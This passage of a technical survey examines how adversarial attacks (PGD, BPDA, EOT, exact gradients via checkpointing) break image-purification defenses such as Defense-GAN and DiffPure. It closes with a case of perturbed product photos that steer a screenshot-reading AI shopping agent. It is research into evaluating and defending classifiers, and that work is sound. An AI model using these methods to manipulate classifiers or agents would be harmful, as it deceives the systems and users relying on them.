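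The results at 2.5 are hard to believe. Increasing the distance by two-thirds lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by 14 and 22 percentage points, but lowers this one's by only about 1, although it was never trained beyond 1.5. When a larger perturbation barely helps the attacker, that is one of the warning signs of a useless gradient. The improvement also comes from about ten gradient steps on 500 pairs in total, plus further PGD training. Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs move the classifier out of one local minimum and let it settle in a better one. That could be right, but the classifier could also have settled where adversarial examples still exist and are only harder for PGD to find.

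PGD has overstated ℓ2 robustness on MNIST before. Schott and colleagues tested a classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and an ℓ2 version of PGD left it with 88% accuracy at a distance of 1.5. The Boundary Attack, which uses the classifier's labels instead of gradients, cut that to 37%. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that, on MNIST, even PGD with 10,000 restarts left accuracy up to 50.4 percentage points higher than the lowest any attack achieved. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports that adversarial training protects less as attacks run longer, and uses attacks of up to a million iterations. 40 or 100 steps of PGD are therefore not enough to establish that the Robust Manifold Defense has 95% accuracy at a distance of 2.5, and it needs testing with gradient-free attacks and much longer searches.

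### Later defenses that invert a generator

*Invert and Defend* keeps Defense-GAN's design but starts the search from a trained encoder's guess, which it refines for 1,000 steps. On MNIST it kept 87% accuracy under BPDA, compared with 79% for Defense-GAN. Under the paper's version of the reparameterized attack, both kept 92%. This second result is weak evidence that either defense is robust, because the same attack left an undefended classifier with 72% accuracy, while a simple one-step attack left it with 18%. The noise-averaged attack of 2019 would be a much better test.

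Schott and colleagues argue that purifying an image and then passing it to an ordinary classifier can't work, because the classifier is as fragile as before. Instead of using a separate classifier, they train one generative model for each digit, search each model's codes for the best match to the input, and choose the digit whose model fits the image best.

Although this also involves a search, the attacker doesn't need to unroll it. Consider a simplified score for class c, the smallest squared distance from x to any image that the class's generator can produce:

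s_c(x) = min over z of ‖G_c(z) − x‖².

A change in x affects this score directly, and also by moving the best code z*. Because z* minimises the score, the score is flat in z there, so the second effect is zero to first order. The gradient is therefore 2(x − G_c(z*)), which the attacker can compute from the finished reconstruction. This shortcut doesn't work for Defense-GAN, because Defense-GAN passes the reconstruction to a separate classifier whose loss the search did not minimise.

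Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically instead of using this formula explicitly. They also designed a special attack, Latent Descent, which repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards its reconstruction by the most likely wrong class. That is the direction in which the wrong class's distance falls fastest. The attack doesn't also try to move away from the right class, which may explain why it wasn't their strongest. At an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, it left accuracy at 85%, while all their ℓ2 attacks together left it at 80%. The defense doesn't yet extend well to harder images. A preliminary version classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

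In 2022, Alirezaei and Tasdizen proposed a similar classifier with a single generator that also takes the class as input. They point out that its gradient contains the difference between the reconstruction and x, and conclude that the design doesn't obfuscate gradients. Under PGD with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, its accuracy was 85.77% on MNIST and 36.92% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They list 92.00% and 71.70% for adversarial training.

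Even the MNIST figure may be too high. Schott and colleagues built a closely related classifier, and their attacks cut the accuracy of its standard version to 8% at the same budget of 0.3 per pixel. The two systems use different generative models, which could explain some of the gap of nearly 78 points, but it is more likely that the PGD test was too weak.

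## Defenses for which no suitable change of variables is known

An attacker could use Defense-GAN's own generator as a candidate for h. Most purifiers have no comparable component, and for some it is doubtful that a useful h exists.

### A purifier that adds adversarial noise

Xiao and Zheng's 2019 defense adds adversarial noise to each input instead of removing it. For an input x, g starts from a random point near x and takes 13 PGD steps towards the class that a second, smaller classifier, f_b, rates least likely. It can change each pixel by up to 0.2, more than six times the attacker's budget of 0.031. The main classifier, f, learns to label these altered images and gets 82.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images right.

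Xiao and Zheng argue that finding a suitable h is extremely hard because it would have to produce adversarial examples for f_b without a search, which would make PGD unnecessary. They are probably right that no good h is available, but their reason is incomplete, because an adversarial example for f_b isn't a fixed point of g either. Once g has pushed an image into the least likely class, another class becomes the least likely, and a second pass would push the image towards that one.

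They also tried the attack. They trained a convolutional network h to imitate g by minimising the squared distance between the two outputs. The network did well on its training images but poorly on new ones, and the attack left 81.1% accuracy, compared with 80.2% under BPDA with the identity. (The paper's main text puts the drop from clean accuracy within 1%, but these figures give 1.8 percentage points.)

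This experiment was a poor test of reparameterization, since it shows only that one network failed to learn g. A perfect imitation of g would give h(z) = g(z), but the attack needs g(h(z)) = h(z), and applying g to its own outputs changes them. Those outputs would also usually lie far outside the attacker's perturbation budget.

Even if no h worked, the defense could still be vulnerable, because the attacker needs only one image near x that the system mislabels, and a change of variables is only one way to look for it. Xiao and Zheng's own results suggest that their white-box attacks were weak, since a black-box attack reduced accuracy further, which is a symptom of obfuscated gradients. Adversarial examples made on a separate network, without access to the defense, cut accuracy to 78.1%, lower than any BPDA attack did. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the gap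 was wider, with accuracy at 40.2% under the black-box attack and 47.9% under BPDA.

Each PGD step in g moves every pixel by a fixed amount, up or down according to the sign of a gradient. A tiny change to x usually flips none of these signs, so g(x) shifts by the same amount as x, and the derivative of g is the identity matrix. The attacker needs to know how g(x) jumps when signs do flip, but the derivative doesn't contain that information. Exact differentiation is therefore no better than BPDA with the identity. Xiao and Zheng also tried replacing the sign function with smooth approximations. This worked when g had only one or two steps, but the errors built up with more steps, and the attack hardly ever succeeded beyond about five.

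### Nine defenses that optimise at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defenses that run an iterative procedure on every input. Seven purify the image and two adjust the classifier. The robustness originally reported on CIFAR-10 was too high for all nine. Xiao and Zheng's defense was not among those tested.

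In the largest drops, one purifier's accuracy fell from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%, another's from 65.1% to 12.6%, and that of a third, which uses an energy-based model, from 69.7% to 33.7%. Five defenses kept more than half their accuracy because they were built on classifiers that were already robust. Four of them made the classifier slightly worse, and the fifth made no difference.

None of the attacks used a change of variables. Most relied on AutoPGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Five used BPDA, and two used APGD without BPDA, one of them with EOT. One attack transferred adversarial examples from the undefended classifier, and one used only the system's output labels.

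The transfer attack exposed an easy mistake to make in the original evaluation, which used images transferred from AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that returns the clean image whenever it fails, and the underlying classifier resisted most attacks, so most of the "adversarial" images were clean. The defended system scored 60.9% on the transferred images. When Croce and colleagues instead raised the loss as far as possible on every image, it scored 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the classifier alone.

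### Why diffusion purifiers are a poor fit

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove Gaussian noise from images a little at a time. A diffusion purifier first adds noise to the input, in the hope of drowning the adversarial perturbation, and then removes the noise over many steps. In the common discrete version, each step is

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t z_t,

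where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in x_t, z_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and α_t, ᾱ_t and σ_t are constants from the noise schedule. The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022. On CIFAR-10 it takes about 100 such steps in a continuous-time version.

The change of variables looks ill-suited to these purifiers, though this is an inference from how they work and not a published result. Because g adds fresh noise, g(h(z)) differs from one run to the next and can't always equal h(z), whatever h is. The differences are large enough to lower accuracy even on clean images. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, Du and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy for the classifier alone and 89.0% after one pass through DiffPure. An attacker could try to account for this by averaging over noise around h(z), as the 2019 attack on Defense-GAN did, but would need a good estimate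 of how the purifier alters images.

It is also unclear what h should be. If h were the diffusion model itself, run from pure noise to a finished image, it would be at least as deep as the computation the attacker wants to avoid, whereas Defense-GAN's generator needs a single pass. The diffusion model's range is also less helpful, because its starting noise has as many dimensions as the image and, if sampling adds no further noise, it can reach almost any image, including those that the purifier would change. A one-pass generator would take less computation, but it would have to match a given photograph to within 8 brightness levels at every pixel.

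### Why BPDA with the identity is weak here

BPDA with the identity defeated PixelDefend, but it works poorly against diffusion-based defenses. Du and colleagues used it to attack DiffPure at a budget of 8/255, averaging over 20 noise draws, and accuracy stayed at 86%. A comparable attack with exact gradients cut accuracy to 42%.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, explain the failure by comparing how different purifiers change clean images. Blurring filters and JPEG compression leave an image close to the original, while diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes. They conclude that the identity no longer describes the purifier. This doesn't quite follow, since a purifier that brightened every pixel by the same amount would change the image a lot and still have the identity as its derivative. Their better evidence comes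 from adding small random perturbations to the input. In many places the purified output moved in the same direction whether the pixel had gone up or down, whereas the output of an identity function would have moved with the pixel.

Their attack results fit this explanation. They made adversarial images using a light diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on the same classifier behind other purifiers. At a budget of 4/255, images made by BPDA, with the identity in place of the purifier's gradient, fooled the classifier 78% of the time behind a mean filter but only 16% behind DiffPure. When they differentiated through the light purifier instead, success against DiffPure rose to 64%. An attacker may therefore not need DiffPure's own gradient if a shorter purifier behaves similarly.

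### From approximate to exact gradients

For years the main obstacle was memory, because ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every network evaluation until the backward pass. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports memory use of up to 25 GB for only five denoising steps with a 2 GB model.

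Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under that attack. *ADBM* (2024) notes that later work found the attack flawed, and argues that the replacement attacks were still insufficient, in some cases because they used too few steps or noise samples. One of these replacements, from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), differentiates directly through a coarser copy of DiffPure with steps five times as long.

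Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, blamed vanishing and exploding gradients as well as memory. Their remedy was to add a loss at intermediate steps, so that part of the gradient had a shorter path back to the input. At a sample of noise levels t, the attack compares the image x_t on its way into the noise with the image x'_t on its way out, and pushes the two apart:

maximise L_class + λ · E_t[α(t) · d(x_t, x'_t)],

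where L_class is the classifier's loss, d is a distance, and λ and α(t) are weights. To save memory, they computed the gradient one segment of the process at a time. They reported that DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.88%.

Much of that fall disappeared under a stricter test. The original evaluation counted the attack as successful as soon as one random purification led to a wrong label, which can happen by chance. Du and colleagues re-ran the attack, saved its images, purified each one 50 times and averaged the predictions. DiffPure's accuracy with this method was 61.57%.

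Their own attack drops the added loss and uses the exact gradient of the classifier's loss. Activation checkpointing makes this affordable:

1. Run the purifier forward without recording its internal computations, but save the image at each step and the random noise used there.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss at the purified image.
3. Re-run the last step from its saved image and noise, this time recording the computation, and carry the gradient back across it.
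4. Discard the recording and do the same for the step before, until the gradient reaches x.

With checkpointing, the attacker holds only one recorded step in memory at a time, plus the saved images, which are small. This roughly doubled the running time in Du and colleagues' test. On their hardware, ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps of an energy-based purifier, while checkpointing handled all 1,500. Checkpointing computes the true gradient for one set of noise draws, and they apply EOT by averaging the gradients over 20 sets.

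An attacker can still lose the exact gradient by accident if the purifier is itself an optimiser. Suppose each step is x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇U(x_k), where U measures how implausible an image is. The derivative of the step is I − ηH, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of U. *TARO* (2026) points out that code that treats ∇U as a constant drops the term with H, so the attack is no longer truly white-box. Here only I is left at every step, so the attack reduces to BPDA with the identity.

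The figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much the method matters:

| Attack | Gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT, run by Du and colleagues | Identity in place of the purifier | 86.08% |
| Original evaluation | Adjoint approximation | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack, as Kang and colleagues reported it | Segment by segment, with added losses | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, re-scored by Du and colleagues | The same | 61.57% |
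| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) | Exact, with checkpointing and EOT | 55.96% |
| APGD with EOT, run by Du and colleagues | Exact, with checkpointing | 42.75% |

The last two rows both use exact gradients but differ by 13 points. Sampling error on 510 images is about four points either way, so the number of attack steps, the number of noise draws and the scoring rule probably matter too. The 2024 paper also re-tested GDMP, which uses a diffusion model to purify each image several times, and measured 40.97% accuracy instead of the claimed 90.10%.

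### An expensive gradient is not a useless one

DiffPure's gradient takes a lot of memory to compute, but it is usable. An attack using the exact gradient of the plain classification loss did better than one designed to work around bad gradients. Similarly, the energy-based purifier kept 50% accuracy under BPDA but almost none under exact gradients. For both purifiers, checkpointing eliminated most of the extra memory use.

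Attacks on a compression purifier called Hyperprior succeeded with a learned stand-in but failed with the true gradient, the reverse of what happened with diffusion. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested purifiers that compress and decompress each image, using ImageNet photographs. Hyperprior's gradient takes little compute, but PGD with that gradient left accuracy at 79%, the same as on clean images. Replacing the gradient with random numbers made almost no difference. When they trained a separate network to imitate Hyperprior and used it as the BPDA stand-in, accuracy fell to 1% at a budget of 4/255.

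### Real robustness, or an attack that is still too weak

Under the best published attacks, DiffPure still classifies about 42% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Some of this robustness may be real, because the added noise hides small perturbations and an attacker has to find a change that survives most random draws. *ADBM* tested DiffPure with five denoising steps and varying amounts of noise. The setting with the highest clean accuracy (92.4%) had 42.2% accuracy under attack, while the setting with the lowest (87.9%) had 49.0%. One would expect this trade-off if noise gives some real protection, although more noise also makes the attacker's gradient less reliable.

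In their study of compression, Räber and colleagues argue that realistic reconstructions make a classifier truly robust. One of their purifiers, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, which controls how much plausible detail it fills in where compression removed it. At 4/255, accuracy after 400 PGD steps was 19% with high realism and 8% with low realism. They attribute the protection to realism itself because accuracy falls almost to zero at larger budgets, as expected if the gradients are useful to the attack. Part of the gap arises because the high-realism version is also more accurate on clean images (62% versus 46%).

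The results also show that a short attack can make a defense look more robust than it is. The high-realism version kept 36% accuracy after 10 PGD steps, nearly twice its accuracy after 400. It lost less than two points between 100 and 400 steps, so at this budget longer runs of the same attack would probably lower accuracy only slightly, though a different attack might lower it more. Putting CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that were already robust lowered accuracy in every case.

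The same uncertainty now affects AI agents that act on screenshots. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to choose one of five products from pictures of a web shop. The attacker altered the photo of a wrong product, by up to 64/255 per pixel, to make the agent choose it. Lin and colleagues ran diffusion purifiers on overlapping tiles of the page, because shrinking the page to the diffusion model's usual size destroyed detail the agent needed.

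Accuracy was 85.0% with a fixed-noise purifier when the attacker knew the agent's model but not the defense. It was 87.5% with DC-4, which adds more noise to the regions that the model attends to. Lin and colleagues then attacked through the purifiers with exact gradients, checkpointing and two noise draws per step. Accuracy fell to 50.8% with the fixed-noise purifier and 57.5% with DC-4. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% under BPDA.

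They treat the diffusion figures as upper bounds, and their checks support that. On 20 of the 60 pages, they tripled the number of steps and added a restart with APGD. The fixed-level purifier lost another 15 points, so the original attack had stopped too early. DC-4 lost only 2.5 points, and using eight noise draws instead of two lowered its accuracy by no more than that. This is modest evidence that DC-4's remaining accuracy is real, but 20 pages are too few to confirm this.

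Evaluations of new purifiers increasingly use gradient attacks with repeated noise draws. *NADD* (2026), for example, tests its purifier on 512 images using PGD with 20 EOT samples, which is a much stronger test than BPDA with the identity.
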